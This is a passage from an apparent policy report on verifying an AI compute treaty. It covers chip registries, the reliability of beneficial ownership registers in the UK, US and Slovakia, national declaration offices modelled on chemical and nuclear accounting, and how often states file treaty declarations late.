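Many oil and gas companies publicly asked the EPA to keep the programme. But Santarsiero shows, from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, that the industry privately pressed the EPA to weaken the new methane rule. Owners of AI chips might likewise accept a registry but lobby over what it counts.

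### What would be different for chips

Counting chips requires no emission factor, so two honest people counting the same 10,000 H100s should get the same answer. Engineers' honest estimates of a gas field's emissions can differ by a factor of three. This is another reason for a registry to record chips rather than owners' figures for computing speed.

Careless filing would remain, but it is the easiest problem to fix. Officials could use the EPA's checks almost unchanged. The number of serial numbers should equal the number of chips, and no serial number should appear in two companies' reports. Software could also compare each site's chip count with its power capacity. The EPA says that Toxics Release Inventory staff call the factories with the largest increases and decreases. Officials could likewise start by calling the sites whose numbers had changed most.

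A competent liar could pass all of these checks. The readings that auditors in Gujarat invented were plausible, and an owner who leaves 1,000 chips out of a report can also leave out their serial numbers and power use.

The authority could still look for the Gujarat pattern, an unusual number of reports just below a limit. It would need reports from owners on both sides of the limit, so if inspections started at 1,000 chips, it could require reports from anyone with at least 500. An unusual number of owners reporting 950 to 999 chips would then stand out. Some of those reports might be accurate, because owners might have stopped buying chips to avoid inspections, so officials would have to count the chips at a sample of these sites before concluding that reports were false.

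If private auditors do the counting, the evidence strongly favours the Gujarat reforms over the usual arrangement. The authority would assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on all owners and repeat some of their counts. It wouldn't need to repeat many. If it rechecks a random fifth of reports, an auditor who falsifies five has a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵), and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance. Recounts would also be more conclusive than they were in Gujarat. Pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor can blame a mismatch on the weather or the production schedule, but chips should still be in their racks a week later unless the owner has recorded a move.

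The Gujarat factories were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of capital, and most of them made textiles. A large cloud company has more to lose from a scandal, but it also has far more money to influence an auditor. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

A bigger difference is that Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings and helped design the experiment. A national authority under an AI treaty might be happy for its own companies to report too few chips, since the unreported chips would strengthen the country as well as the company. Auditors that authority chose and paid would then have much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. To avoid this, the treaty body would have to choose the auditors itself, or at least use its own inspectors for the recounts.

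## How accurate company ownership registers are

An owner can report chip counts accurately and still stay out of a compute registry by dividing the chips among companies that look unrelated. Suppose a country requires reports from anyone with at least 1,000 AI chips, and an investor has 12,000 H100s. If the investor splits them evenly among 13 shell companies (companies with no real business), each owns about 923 and none has to report. A rule that combines the holdings of companies under common ownership would catch this only if officials knew that all 13 had the same beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company.

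Shell companies are cheap to set up. In 2018 the anti-corruption group Global Witness found a British agent that would create one for £14 in as little as six hours. Thirteen would have cost £182, while 12,000 H100s cost about $375 million at 2025 prices. The investor's main extra expense would be housing the chips in separate buildings, to avoid a rule that counts all the chips on one campus together.

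A shell company can also hide foreign control. This wouldn't change a country's chip count, but other governments would want to know if a rival was using French shell companies to train models it couldn't train at home. Officials can ask for owners' names, as the FRONTIER Act would require of American AI developers, but they also need a way to check them. General company registers provide the best evidence of how hard that is.

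### The British register before identity checks

In June 2016 the UK began requiring companies to name their "people with significant control". These are people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise have significant influence. Companies House, the registrar, published the information companies filed without verifying it.

Global Witness and volunteers from the charity DataKind UK analysed the register as it stood on 1 March 2018. About 3.6 million companies, 87% of those covered, had named at least one controlling person. The analysts also found many entries that could conceal the real owner:

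- 335,010 companies stated that they had no controlling person.
- 10,150 named a foreign company from a country without an eligible stock exchange, although the rules accept a foreign company only if it is listed on one. Of these foreign companies, 72% had links to secrecy jurisdictions, where ownership is hard to trace.
- More than 9,000 named one of just 31 people, each of whom supposedly controlled over 100 companies.
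- 328 belonged to circles in which, for example, company A named company B as its owner and B named A.

The largest of these figures, about 8% of all the companies covered, is also the hardest to interpret, because a company with five equal shareholders can truthfully state that nobody holds more than 25%. Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5%, but most of those companies had filed nothing. Global Witness thought the true rate was far higher but couldn't calculate it, because it had no independent record of who owned the companies.

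Some clusters of companies looked suspicious. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% claimed to have no controlling person. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of 1,157 companies made this claim, and a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion was the director of 761 of them. Other errors were innocent. A cabinet minister's company claimed to have no controlling person, although he and his wife each held more than 25%. His spokesman blamed the error on an accountant. One registered owner had a date of birth in the future.

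Outsiders could find all this because anyone can download the British register. A compute registry would probably be confidential, so the national authority would have to run such searches itself.

### Foreign companies that own British property

A second British register gives better evidence on missing entries, because researchers could compare it with an independent list. Since 2022, foreign companies that own British property have had to register their beneficial owners. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared this register with the Land Registry's list of properties in England and Wales owned by overseas companies.

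Six months after the deadline, the researchers searched the new register for the companies on the Land Registry's list and could not find about 5,500 of them. About 300 of these were exempt because they had bought their property before 1999, and up to 800 had already sold it. The researchers also estimated that they had missed up to 1,100 matches, because the two lists shared no identification number and they had to match companies by name. After allowing for all this, they concluded that between 3,400 and 4,900 companies, or 12% to 17% of the overseas companies that owned property, had broken the law by not registering.

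That is a poor result for a register of buildings, which can't move and whose legal owners the government already knew. Chips are easier to hide, and a national authority would start without a complete list of their owners.

Companies that did register often revealed little. The public could not see essential information about the owners of 71% of the 152,000 properties. The government could see some of what was hidden from the public, but it too lacked essential information on about 38% of the companies. Much of the problem was in the law itself. At least 27% of the companies were part of a trust, in which one person holds property for another's benefit, and the register could show the holder without showing who benefited. Another 10% named no beneficial owner at all, usually because they said they had identified nobody who met the definition. Advani and colleagues point out that five sanctioned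 oligarchs could each own 20% of a company without any of them having to appear on the register.

The law required a British professional, such as a lawyer or accountant, to verify each filing. The professional checked the identities of the people named, but did not have to verify a statement that there was nobody to name.

Advani and colleagues recommend lowering the reporting threshold from 25% to 5% and making companies report the size of each holding. Reporting the sizes seems especially useful, because if the named owners hold 60% between them, officials can see that 40% is unaccounted for.

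### Identity checks since November 2025

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to demand proof of identity. New directors and controlling owners have had to provide it since 18 November 2025, and existing ones had about a year to do so. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that around 90% of live companies had complied by November 2026 and that the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives a slightly earlier figure of 88.1% for 11 November, with another 11.4% on a route to compliance or enforcement.

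These percentages count companies, and owners had been much slower to confirm their identity. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reported that only 42% of controlling owners had done so by the end of June, compared with 55% of directors. The share of owners must have risen before the November deadline, but some owners have a different deadline from their company's, so the share may still be below 90%.

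Identity checks make it much harder to register an invented person or use a stolen name. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Darth Vader as a past embarrassment, and the checks should prevent such entries. But a nominee, a real person who lends their name to the true owner, can pass the checks with a genuine passport. The checks also don't stop a company from falsely claiming that it has no controlling owner.

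Identity checks do not yet cover everyone. The government has set no date for checking limited partnerships or the officers of companies that control other companies, according to Spotlight on Corruption. People who file documents on a company's behalf won't have to prove their identity until the end of 2027 at the earliest (PKF Francis Clark, 2026).

The fines would hardly deter the owner of a large cluster. Companies House can fine people up to £2,000, less than a tenth of the price of one H100. In September 2026, the first three directors to be convicted received fines of £80, £166 and £307, plus costs (Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026)). A ban from running companies would deter a real director more, though perhaps not a nominee.

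### The American register and its deletion

The United States tried to build a similar register but has since exempted almost all companies. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, starting on 1 January 2024. On 26 March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States.

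The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also said it would delete the information it already held on Americans, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

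Twenty-one attorneys general sued in federal court in Oregon on 27 October 2026. They argue that the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses and defeats the purpose of the act. They want the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to complete by February 2027 (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

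For now, a foreign buyer who wants to hide American chips can form an American company to own them, because that company doesn't have to tell FinCEN who controls it. A foreign company buying the same chips might have to.

The case also weakens the argument that Congress could have protected the 2023 cluster-reporting duty by writing it into law. The Corporate Transparency Act is still in force, but officials used exemptions to remove nearly all of its effect. A law creating a compute registry should therefore limit who can be exempted. It should also require officials to keep old records for a fixed period, because the material balance depends on those records.

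### Slovakia's professional guarantors

Slovakia puts more of the risk on the people who file. Since 2017, companies that supply the state or receive public money above certain amounts have had to join its Register of Public Sector Partners. A lawyer, notary, auditor, banker or tax adviser has to file for the company, identify its beneficial owners and publish a document explaining how they were identified, according to Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers*.

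Anyone can challenge an entry in court with a reasoned claim, and the company then has to prove that the entry is true. If it can't, the court can fine it the amount it gained from the public contract or, if that can't be calculated, between €10,000 and €1 million. Its managers face fines of €10,000 to €100,000 and a ban from running any company. Unless the professional who filed the entry can show that they took proper care, they guarantee payment of the managers' fines (Taylor Wessing, 2019). A company that the court removes from the register can't register again for two years, so it also loses its public business.

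The rules also cover the case of the five oligarchs, because Slovak law counts people together if they act together, and presumes they do if, for example, they belong to the same family or tend to vote the same way. In June 2020 the Slovak register had 78,608 owners for 28,358 companies, an average of 2.8 per company, compared with 1.13 in Britain two years earlier. Broader rules may explain part of the difference, but the Slovak companies may also have had more complicated ownership.

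Each year, the professional must verify the owners as of 31 December and notify the court by the end of February, unless the company registers a change of ownership in the meantime (Mondaq, 2019).

IFLR's *Slovak Republic* explains that a company with three €50,000 contracts from the same authority didn't have to register, because each contract was below the threshold and the law didn't add them up. If a compute registry set its threshold per purchase, a chip owner could avoid registering in the same way by making several small purchases. Some companies also asked to leave the Slovak register after a court had started investigating them, to avoid the penalties. In 2020 the Open Government Partnership reported complaints from Transparency International Slovakia about inconsistent data and unconnected government registers.

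Slovakia's system looks the strongest of the four in design, but nobody has measured well how often its entries are true. The company also normally chooses and pays the professional who verifies its entry, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. Personal liability should make a lawyer in that role more careful than those auditors were, if somebody challenges the entry.

### False, missing and outdated entries compared

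| Register | False entries | Missing entries | Outdated entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK companies, 2016 to 2025 | Hardly any checks when companies filed | Companies House could see who had filed nothing, but accepted claims of no owner | Yearly confirmation by the company |
| UK companies, since November 2025 | Identity checks stop invented people but not nominees | Warning letters, fines and prosecutions; claims of no owner remain a gap | Yearly confirmation by the company |
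| Foreign owners of UK property | A professional checks the identities of named owners | Officials can compare with the land register and block sales | Yearly update, so a change can go unreported for almost a year |
| US companies, since March 2025 | No reports to check | Exempt from reporting | FinCEN plans to delete old entries on Americans |
| Slovak public-sector partners | A professional shares the liability, and anyone can go to court | A company that doesn't register can't get the contracts that require it | Yearly verification by the professional |

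### Checks for a compute registry and what they would cost

A compute registry could start with British-style identity checks on each chip owner's directors, its beneficial owners and the person who files. In Britain the online check is free and usually takes minutes (Companies House, 2025). The check wouldn't expose a nominee, but it would give officials a real person to question.

Each owner should also submit a chart of everyone who holds at least 5% of it, showing the size of each holding and any trusts or companies in between. For a firm with one or two owners, this might take an hour. An investment fund with owners in several countries could need days of legal work, although it has probably done some of this work already for its bank.

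The authority could then search the charts for apparently separate companies with the same owners, directors, address or lender. To link the 13 shell companies in the example, it would need records from companies below the 1,000-chip threshold, which wouldn't otherwise file. It could get their names from chip sellers and building operators, or require a one-page ownership form from anyone with at least 100 chips. A match should lead to questions rather than an automatic penalty, because unrelated companies often share an address. Global Witness counted more than 208,000 British companies at the addresses of "company factories", which register companies in bulk.

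Professional guarantors would cost more. If a lawyer needed 20 hours a year at $400 an hour, the bill would be $8,000 a year. That is about 0.03% of the price of 1,000 H100s but 1.6% of the price of 16, so it would make sense to require a guarantor only for large holdings and for smaller ones with suspicious ownership. As with auditors, the authority should assign the guarantors and pay them from a levy.

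Unregistered owners are easier to deal with before they have their chips. Sellers could refuse to deliver any large order without a valid registry number, and data centres could refuse to install it. Honest buyers would lose a little time on their first purchase. Smugglers and private resellers would ignore the rule, so the authority would still need to trace serial numbers.

Owners could confirm their details once a year and report any change of control within, say, 14 days. Most would have no changes to report, and the yearly confirmation would take a few minutes. Fines for false or late reports should rise with the value of the chips, since even Slovakia's €1 million fine is small next to a $375 million cluster.

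Some companies will trace their ownership to a jurisdiction that won't confirm who ultimately owns them. The authority could borrow the Slovak rule and make these companies prove their owners' identities. If a company couldn't do so, the authority would treat its chips as part of a reportable holding, however few it had, and send inspectors to count them.

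## The national office that compiles the declaration

Once officials know who owns the chips, they still have to turn the registry into a declaration. They must pick out the entries the treaty covers, add the government's own computers, get other ministries to approve the result and file it on time. Governments already do similar work for chemicals and nuclear material, and the American team that processes companies' declarations under the chemical weapons treaty has only three people.

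### From the registry to a filed declaration

Suppose a treaty requires each country to declare by 31 March the chips that were on its territory on 31 December. The office can start in the autumn by listing everyone who may have to report, including last year's filers, recent chip buyers, data-centre tenants and large electricity users. It then sends forms early enough for owners to count their chips on 31 December.

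Owners and building operators reply by 31 January, and the office spends February chasing missing replies and checking the rest. If an operator lists four tenants and only three have filed, the office knows which one is missing and would send it a reminder, then a fine, then an inspector.

Next, the office removes duplicates. Suppose a colocation building has 10,000 H100s. One tenant owns 4,000 and another owns 3,500. A third leases 2,500 from a finance company, and both report them, so the forms add up to 12,500. When the office sorts the forms by serial number, 2,500 numbers appear twice. It keeps one entry for each chip and records the finance company as the owner and the tenant as the holder. The operator's form has no chip count, so it adds nothing to the total.

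The office then applies the treaty's definitions by converting chip counts into the treaty's unit, dropping sites below its threshold and removing chips that domestic companies hold abroad. Declaring too much is also a mistake, because it gives other governments information they have no right to.

In March the office adds the government's own clusters and asks the defence and security ministries to clear the draft. Companies should get a few days to check their entries. The foreign ministry then files the declaration.

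Some errors will surface only after filing, so the treaty should treat corrections as routine, as nuclear accounting already does. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires operators in the EU to report whatever information they have on the reporting date and correct it later if necessary. The registry's history of changes would help inspectors tell a late correction from a cover-up.

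### How a chemical plant's form reaches The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which 193 countries have ratified, bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Each state names a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague. In the United States the national authority is the State Department, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the 2024 AI survey, collects the declarations from industry.

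Suppose an American plant made 50 tonnes last year of a chemical on Schedule 3, the treaty's list of chemicals with large commercial uses. The threshold is 30 tonnes, so the plant has to file. Its forms are due at BIS by 28 February, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and it can send them through a secure website, by email or by post. BIS checks the forms for completeness and accuracy, adds them to a national report and sends the report to the State Department. The State Department forwards it to the OPCW with declarations from the Defense Department and other agencies. The Convention gives states 90 days from the end of the year, so BIS and the State Department have about a month. If the OPCW later inspects the plant, BIS officials escort the inspectors.

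The Commerce Department describes this process in its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, which it wrote after a consultation in March 2025. It received 654 declarations, reports and notices that year. Handling them cost $424,221 for three employees and some printing, or about $650 per filing. If the employees worked on nothing else, each filing took about 9.5 hours of staff time.

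Companies spend less time than that on most forms. BIS estimates 2.5 hours for a Schedule 3 declaration and 11.9 hours for a Schedule 2 declaration, which covers more dangerous chemicals. These estimates are rough because they come from a trial with nine companies before the programme began. BIS offers a one-page form for certain plants where nothing has changed, but estimates that it takes 5.1 hours instead of 5.3. The plant still has to gather its records to confirm that nothing has changed. A "no changes" form for chip owners would probably save just as little time.

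Inspections are a much bigger burden. The *Supporting Statement* allows 577 hours for each of the 21 plants inspected, and together these inspections make up over three-quarters of the programme's total burden on industry. The 577-hour figure looks too high, because companies reported an average cost of $11,928 per inspection, which is about 211 hours at the hourly rate BIS uses.

BIS could not simply reuse the reports that chemical companies already filed under environmental law. Those laws did not cover some of the relevant chemicals, and they applied to manufacturers but not to companies that only processed or consumed chemicals. A compute office would have the same problem if it tried to reuse energy surveys.

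A compute registry would find one CWC rule especially useful: a plant that exceeded a Schedule 2 threshold in any of the past three years must keep filing, and enters zero if it was below the threshold last year. This lets the OPCW see that the plant's activity fell, rather than just finding it missing from the list. The rule BIS proposed for AI clusters in 2024 had no equivalent requirement.

### Nuclear accounts that run all year

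Countries under nuclear safeguards keep a "state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material" and use it to report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The American system is a database called the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, manages it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, co-sponsors it.

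When a site ships enriched uranium, it files a transaction report. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that each report takes an hour and a quarter. When the site takes a physical inventory, it files a list of what it found and a material balance within 30 days of starting the inventory, according to slides from the U.S. Department of Energy (2016). NMMSS software checks each report for errors such as wrong codes, and analysts then check it by hand and contact the site about any discrepancies. The analysts also periodically compare each site's accounts with its physical inventory. For sites where the IAEA applies safeguards, NMMSS uses the results to produce reports for the IAEA.

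Those sites are a tiny part of the database. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it offers a list of eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses from it. *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material* (Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree) reports four commercial sites under limited safeguards and one government site under full safeguards. NMMSS also covers privately owned material and government material for national security. A government can evidently keep one set of accounts for everything it has and declare only the part that a treaty covers.

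NMMSS processes more than half a million records a year and produces nearly 10,000 reports. A compute registry could easily have to process as many records. The hypothetical country that received 600,000 chips in a year would need at least one new record for each, so software would have to do most of the checking. Rubenstone and colleagues report that NMMSS's own software has fallen behind. Some sites still send electronic copies of old paper forms, which analysts may have to retype, and nobody has rebuilt the underlying platform for some time. Many experienced accountants are also retiring, and the office needs to record what they know before they leave.

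In the EU, the European Commission keeps the accounts under the treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Operators report directly to the Commission, and their governments have no right to intervene, as Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Operators only have to tell their governments what they send. The Commission may then pass the data to the IAEA.

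The deadlines are much tighter than under the CWC. Operators report changes within 15 days of the end of each month, and file even if nothing has changed. They take a physical inventory every calendar year, never more than 14 months after the last one, and send the results within 30 days. They must declare a new site's technical details at least 200 days before its first nuclear material arrives.

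The European Commission's regulation lets a national authority combine small holders of nuclear material into one reporting unit if together they hold no more than one "effective kilogram", a measure that weights material by type and enrichment. Each holder still counts its own material and appears separately in the inventory. Under the previous rules, from 2005, the Commission monitored around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders. University departments with a few dozen AI chips each could also report as a group, through their university or a research ministry.

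If owners reported directly to an international body, it would be harder for a government to alter companies' figures. Few governments outside the EU would accept this, though, and it wouldn't help with chips the government itself owned.

### How many people a compute office would need

The size of the office depends mainly on the number of reports and the time each one takes:

caseworkers = reports per year × hours per report ÷ hours each person works per year

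For a large country with a 1 MW threshold, the 1,400 respondents that the US government expects for its energy survey are a reasonable starting point for estimating the number of filers. This estimate assumes that 1,400 building operators file once a year and that the office spends four hours on each of their short reports. It also assumes that 1,400 chip owners file twice a year, at 15 hours per report. That is about 50% longer than the average chemical filing takes, because officials would have to check serial numbers, ownership charts and power capacity. The total is 47,600 hours a year. At 2,080 hours per person, the figure BIS uses, the office would need 23 caseworkers.

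The staffing estimate is sensitive to the hours spent on each owner's report, which are a guess. The office would need about 16 caseworkers at 9.5 hours per report, the chemical average, and 43 at 30 hours. The first year would take longer, since every owner would be new to the form and the office would have no earlier figures for comparison.

The office would also need specialists, however many reports it received. A plausible minimum is 12:

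- four people to build and secure the database
- two hardware engineers who know the chip models and can tell whether a site's power fits its chip count
- two investigators to trace owners and unexplained chips
- two lawyers
- one official with a high security clearance to deal with the defence ministry
- a director.

Some caseworkers should have accounting or audit experience, because much of the job is reconciling two sets of figures. All caseworkers also need to communicate well by telephone. Rubenstone and colleagues call open communication with the reporting sites fundamental to accurate accounts, and NMMSS holds an annual training conference for its users.

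That makes 35 people. At the BIS rate of about $141,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.9 million a year, although good chip engineers would expect higher pay. Hosting inspectors would cost extra. BIS spends an average of $24,731 on each chemical inspection, and its 21 inspections cost more than processing all the declarations.

If a much lower threshold brought in another 20,000 small owners, each filing one report a year that took three hours to process, the office would need 29 more caseworkers. Group filing would save most of this work, or at least move it to universities and trade bodies. The treaty could also reduce the number of sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty body require a country to move its AI chips into fewer facilities if there were too many to monitor.

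Smaller countries would need a smaller office but most of the same skills. For the CWC, the Bureau of Industry and Security runs a programme to teach other governments how to set up a national authority and handle declarations. A compute treaty could include a similar programme, along with free registry software.

### Which ministry should run it

In most countries, the trade ministry is probably the best place for the office. It often handles export controls, so its staff know the chips and the companies. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security also has nearly three decades of experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention and can require companies to answer its questions under the Defense Production Act.

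An energy ministry knows the buildings and the power grid, but it may own some of the largest computers. The US Energy Department, for example, would be counting its own supercomputers. A statistics office is good at surveys, but it would probably need a new law before it could give inspectors an address it had collected for statistics. A security agency could handle classified sites and would be the hardest to deceive. However, companies might be wary of giving it their records, and other governments would have more reason to doubt a declaration from an intelligence service.

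The ministry that runs the office may also be responsible for promoting the industry. China's industry ministry and the European Commission, for example, both collect figures on an industry they are trying to expand. A ministry with both roles may overstate its figures to show progress, or understate them to spare companies an inspection.

Euratom has had this conflict since 1958. Its founding treaty requires it to create the conditions for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries" and also to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material. The Commission can issue warnings, withdraw benefits, put a site under outside administration or take its material away. Mildenstein lists eight decisions to impose sanctions, all between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, and in the eighth the Commission placed a German fuel company under administration. The list alone doesn't show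 whether there were so few sanctions because operators mostly obeyed or because the Commission was reluctant to punish an industry it was supposed to promote.

Euratom's role in promoting the nuclear industry gave it one reason to count nuclear material carefully. In the 1950s Europe needed American nuclear material, and the United States insisted that its exports remain traceable and in civilian use. Without credible accounts, the industry couldn't have grown. A country that imports its AI chips may be in the same position if the exporter demands proof of where the chips are. The United States and China, which design their own chips, have much less to lose from a poor count.

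Giving a compute office its own budget and a director whom the minister can't easily dismiss could reduce the conflict. Its staff should have no role in subsidies, permits or computing targets. The foreign ministry should file the declaration, as the State Department does for chemicals, so that at least one other ministry sees the figures before they leave the country.

### Classified and military clusters

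The civilian office usually can't collect data on secret sites. BIS's rules for the CWC don't apply to the Defense and Energy Departments, or to other agencies that opt out, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Its rules for a separate nuclear agreement with the IAEA also exclude the CIA and the State Department (Code of Federal Regulations, as of early 2026). These are some of the agencies most likely to run classified AI clusters. If a compute law copied the exemptions, someone else would have to collect the missing figures.

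A separate channel would let these agencies report without sending secrets to an ordinary civilian office. From an address and a chip count, a rival could learn where an intelligence agency analyses its data and how much it can process. Even a list of individually harmless sites could be dangerous if it showed which ones mattered most. A small team with security clearances, perhaps in the defence ministry, should collect the same fields as the civilian office, using the same definitions, on an isolated network. The director of the civilian office should have the clearance to check the team's work, because the defence ministry would otherwise be checking its own reports.

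Mixed sites are harder. Suppose a cloud company owns 5,000 chips in a secure hall that only the defence ministry uses. The country would declare 10,000 chips if the company and the ministry both reported them, and none if each left them to the other. The ministry could report the chips and give the company a code to enter on its civilian form in place of the details. Under a similar Euratom rule for transport, a carrier's receipt can show an identifier that leads back to the shipper's and recipient's records when a full description of the nuclear material would be a security risk.

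The EU's nuclear rules also cover sites that switch between civilian and military work. They exempt material and installations that France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons, has assigned to defence. But civilian material in a mixed installation must still appear in the accounts, and the Commission and France agree special procedures for material that might later go to defence. This would be a risky model for AI chips, because a company can switch a cluster from military to civilian work in minutes. A treaty that limits training should count every chip in a mixed cluster, whatever the chip is doing on the day of the count.

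Governments have declared military sites to their rivals before. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons. A compute treaty could likewise have a public declaration and a secret annex. The national office would then have to ensure that every cluster appeared in exactly one of them.

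## How often states fail to file treaty declarations

A national office needs a law that lets it demand answers from companies. Without one, it can be fully staffed and still have nothing to file. Almost every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a national authority, but a third lack the full set of basic laws. Nearly a quarter of the members that declared industrial activities for 2024 did so late.

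### Offices without laws

By 31 July 2025, 28 years after the Convention entered into force, all of its 193 members except Somalia had a national authority, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures", such as bans, penalties and reports on imports and exports of listed chemicals. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had no law or hadn't told the OPCW about one.

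The initial measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical plants to declare. A country that has such plants must also be able to make those plants report and admit inspectors. Only 118 members said they had complete rules on inspectors' access.

Governments have found it easier to name a national authority than to pass legislation. At the end of 2000, 106 of the OPCW's 141 members had given it details of a national authority, but only 53 had notified it of any legislation (OPCW (2001)). The number with laws covering all the initial measures rose from 107 in 2013 to 119 in a later count by the OPCW (2021) and 130 in 2025. At that rate, about two countries a year, the other 63 would need more than 30 years to pass such laws.

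Even these figures come from governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's questionnaire, and the OPCW generally kept the rest in their previous categories. Only nine of the 27 countries without a reported law replied. Some governments reported fewer laws than in earlier years, and a few corrected their answers when the OPCW asked why.

Laws also go out of date. In 2019 members agreed to change Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 members had updated their laws or had no need to. Twelve were working on it, and the other 99 had either not adopted the change or not told the OPCW. Some countries copy the list into their own law and have to amend it each time, while others refer to the Convention's list. A compute law should refer to the treaty's list where the constitution allows, because chipmakers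 release new models far more often than treaty members revise a list of chemicals.

### Late declarations

Members must declare the past year's industrial activities by 31 March. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 countries that declared activities for 2024. Of these, 69 filed on time. Ten of the other 21 filed within a month of the deadline, but Kuwait took almost a year. For 2025, 66 countries with activities to declare met the deadline.

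If a country declared its AI chips as late as Kuwait declared its chemicals, inspectors would receive a 15-month-old inventory.

Another 11 countries filed a "nil" declaration for 2024, stating that they had nothing to declare. The remaining 92 members filed nothing. Most of them probably had no relevant plants, but the list doesn't distinguish them from any that had plants and didn't declare them. An AI treaty should require a nil declaration from every member that has no large clusters to declare. Filing one would take very little time, and a country that was hiding a cluster would have to put a false statement on record.

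Comparing the OPCW's list of filers with its list of laws suggests that legislation helps countries file on time. Of the 90 countries that declared activities, 77 had laws covering all the initial measures, and 15 of those (19%) filed late. Of the 13 without such laws, six (46%) filed late. The second group is small, and governments that pass such laws may be better staffed, so the laws may explain only part of the difference.

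A full set of laws is neither necessary nor sufficient for filing on time. Kenya and Libya filed on time although neither had reported any implementing law. Most late filers, including Ireland and Singapore, had the basic laws. Ireland and Singapore, which both host many data centres, missed the deadline by two and four days. These delays hardly matter, but both states then told the OPCW that they expected difficulties with the next deadline.

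### The missing first declarations

Members failed to file much more often in the Convention's early years. A new member had to file its initial declaration within 30 days, but about a third of members had not done so by the end of 1998 and about a quarter by the end of 1999, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (2000).

In February 2000 the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, wrote to the foreign ministers of the 32 members that still hadn't filed their declarations. He also told the head of the verification division to work on nothing else and to visit capitals if necessary. In his *Opening Statement to the Eighteenth Session of the Executive Council* (2000), he called the effort a "crash project" and said that two countries had filed within two weeks. All the outstanding declarations had arrived by the members' conference in mid-May.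 The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, gave most of the credit to the OPCW's staff.

Three months of personal attention therefore achieved what almost three years of general appeals had not. Many of these governments probably had little to declare and no official who felt responsible for saying so, and probably few were determined to refuse. But the campaign didn't get members to file regularly. By the end of 2000, only 55 had filed annual declarations for 1999, and the OPCW was still concerned.

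Some of the data that states did submit was poor. Exporting and importing countries each had to report their trade in certain listed chemicals, and for 1998 their figures agreed in only about 10% of cases. Two years later, members were still discussing how to declare imports and exports. This is a bad sign for a material balance of chips, which would rely on similar trade figures.

### Why the American declaration took three years

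By the end of 1999, the United States was the only member with a sizeable civilian chemical industry that hadn't declared it, though it had declared its chemical weapons sites and let inspectors into them.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention takes effect | |
| 21 October 1998 | The implementing law takes effect | 18 |
| 25 June 1999 | An executive order divides the work among agencies | 8 |
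| 30 December 1999 | The Commerce Department issues its rules | 6 |
| April 2000 | The United States files its first industry declaration | 4 |

Sources disagree on two of the dates. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hersh and colleagues, 2001) gives a 30-day limit, which implies a deadline in late May 1997, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* says that industry declarations were due by July. Zanders and colleagues date the American filing to April 2000, but the Bureau of Industry and Security later gave March. April is more likely, since companies had until 30 March to submit their forms. Whichever dates are correct, the declaration was almost three years late.

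Passing a law took half of that time. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* blames the delay on neglect and political games between Congress and the White House, which ended only when Congress put the text into a huge spending bill. Agencies then argued over who would do what. Once the rules existed, the government took only about four months to collect the forms and file the first declaration. It covered 84 sites that handled the more sensitive chemicals. The Commerce Department's bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, was still processing forms from an estimated 475 others. A Commerce official praised the industry's cooperation.

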